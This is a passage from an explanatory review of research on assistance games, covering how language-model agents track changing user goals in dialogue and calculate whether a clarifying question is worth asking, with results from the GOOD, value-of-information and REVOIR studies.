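How much the assistant helped depended on which of eight models of human behaviour the researchers trained it with. Two of the models treated people as nearly optimal builders and completed 96% and 97% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst when paired with the full range of simulated people. One of the two roughly matches the noisily rational person in the off-switch game, so an assumption that makes the theorems tractable can describe actual players poorly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of recorded games with some planning, which completed 44% in five minutes.

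### Tracking goals in a conversation

In Minecraft, the person's goal stays fixed, and the designer can specify in advance what a possible goal looks like. In conversation, someone may start by asking for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and later mention that it can't contain dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to goals that change in this way. Hadfield-Menell helped design its method, GOOD ("Goals from Open-ended Dialogue").

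GOOD uses language models to keep a set of candidate goals written in plain English. As the conversation continues, it adds new candidates, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. It gives the ranking to another language model, which decides whether to act or keep talking.

One version of GOOD ranks the candidates by comparing them in pairs. A language model judges which of the two fits the conversation better, and GOOD uses each candidate's wins and losses to estimate its win rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. With the default settings, a candidate with no losses or ties needs three wins before GOOD treats it as certain enough to act on, and a candidate with one loss needs eight.

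A candidate can win every comparison just because the others are worse, so its win rate is not the probability that it is what the person wants. Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When they made sure the right answer was among the candidates, the pairwise method always found it, while simpler prompts succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a language model had to generate the candidates, the pairwise method was right 33% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that simply answered the question.

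GOOD can add hypotheses during a conversation, which Bayesian updating over a fixed set cannot do. But ranking them well doesn't help if GOOD never generates the right one, a problem similar to that of a prior that leaves out the true goal. GOOD's candidates always include an undefined "other" goal, so it can at least select none of the specific goals it has listed.

Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household tasks and programming, with simulated users. They compared it with agents that saw either the whole conversation or a summary but didn't track goals explicitly. In every area, at least one configuration of GOOD performed the tasks as well as these agents or better, with a modest increase in computation per round. But picking the best of seven configurations in each area favours GOOD. Language models did most of the scoring, although their ratings agreed closely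 with people's in a small check.

GOOD asks questions because it is instructed to seek more information when goals are vague or uncertain. It doesn't calculate whether the answer would improve the result enough to justify interrupting the person. It also usually took more rounds than the agents it was compared with.

### Calculating whether to ask

Two studies from 2026 make this calculation. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate the probability of each thing the user might want. For each question the agent could ask, the model predicts the possible answers and how each would change these probabilities. The agent uses these estimates in the one-question-ahead procedure from the shelf example, with a fixed loss per question.

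Researchers compared an agent that calculated the value of a question with agents that asked no questions, asked a fixed number, followed an instruction to ask when unsure, or asked until their confidence reached a threshold. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending a flight and shopping online. The agent that calculated the value of a question matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives and not this agent. The agent only told to ask when unsure gave inconsistent results and did worse than the more structured methods.

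The table shows results for one language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, on a mixture of animal guessing and medical diagnosis. Scores include the loss from asking questions.

| Loss per question | Agent that calculates value | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (fixed number of questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
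| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

In the last row, the agent would have done better by never asking. An ideal maximiser wouldn't expect this, since it can always choose to ask nothing. The language model most likely overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for animals. Looking only one question ahead can't explain the result, because that makes an agent ask too little.

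The stakes affected the agent's questions as the theory predicts. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal, and in one diagnosis the agent kept asking questions for several rounds after the confidence-threshold agent had stopped. The confidence-threshold agent stops at a fixed level of confidence, regardless of how bad a mistake would be.

### When the user can correct the answer

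*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) added the possibility that the user will correct the agent after it acts. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure what a user means by an ambiguous question. A right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing, and any clarification, whether a question beforehand or a correction afterwards, reduces the value by 1. If the assistant gets only one attempt, answering at once is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it asks. If the user will correct a wrong answer, answering at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, which is more than the 9 from asking first, so it answers at once.

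The REVOIR method keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants and simulates what would happen if it asked a question or acted. In a test with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answers, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method in the test asked more questions when corrections were possible.

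In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR and an agent trained to ask useful questions each had to satisfy a user's unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of them when it could see examples of other users' preferences, while the trained agent satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but with one-eleventh as many questions. With the examples, it led that agent by about six percentage points, so its lead seems to depend on what it learned from them about users in general.

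Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR, on ambiguous factual questions, with a version that chose questions for their expected information gain. Using GPT-5.4-mini with one attempt per answer, the information-gain version was slightly more accurate but asked considerably more questions. This fits the earlier point that an answer can be informative without being useful for the decision. A separate comparison using Llama-3.1-8B subtracted a small accuracy penalty for each question or correction. REVOIR came first over most of the range of penalties tested, but another method did better when there was no penalty.

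Agents that were told to reason before acting, but didn't calculate the value of a question, asked very few questions and gave less accurate answers. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason generally made it ask even fewer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of checking whether it had understood the question.

These results come from simulated users. In one check, human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The researchers also set the penalty for each question, so the studies show how well an agent responds to a given penalty but not how much real people mind being interrupted.

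### What ordinary language models can show

Developers do not build today's leading models to maximise an explicit goal that the model is uncertain about. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the usual process as training a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to give answers that people rate highly. They argue that rewarding single answers in this way discourages clarifying questions. A model trained this way may not meet the theorems' conditions, so its failure to ask questions is weak evidence against the theorems. Where it does ask, it may only be imitating its training examples.

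A system can behave like a maximiser without calculating expected utilities as it runs. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off AssistanceZero's search after training, it still built 27% of the house, because its network had learned to choose similar actions directly. An ordinary language model might also have learned to behave this way. A researcher could test this by changing the stakes, the reliability of the user's answers or the chance of a later correction, and checking whether the model's questions change as the theory predicts.
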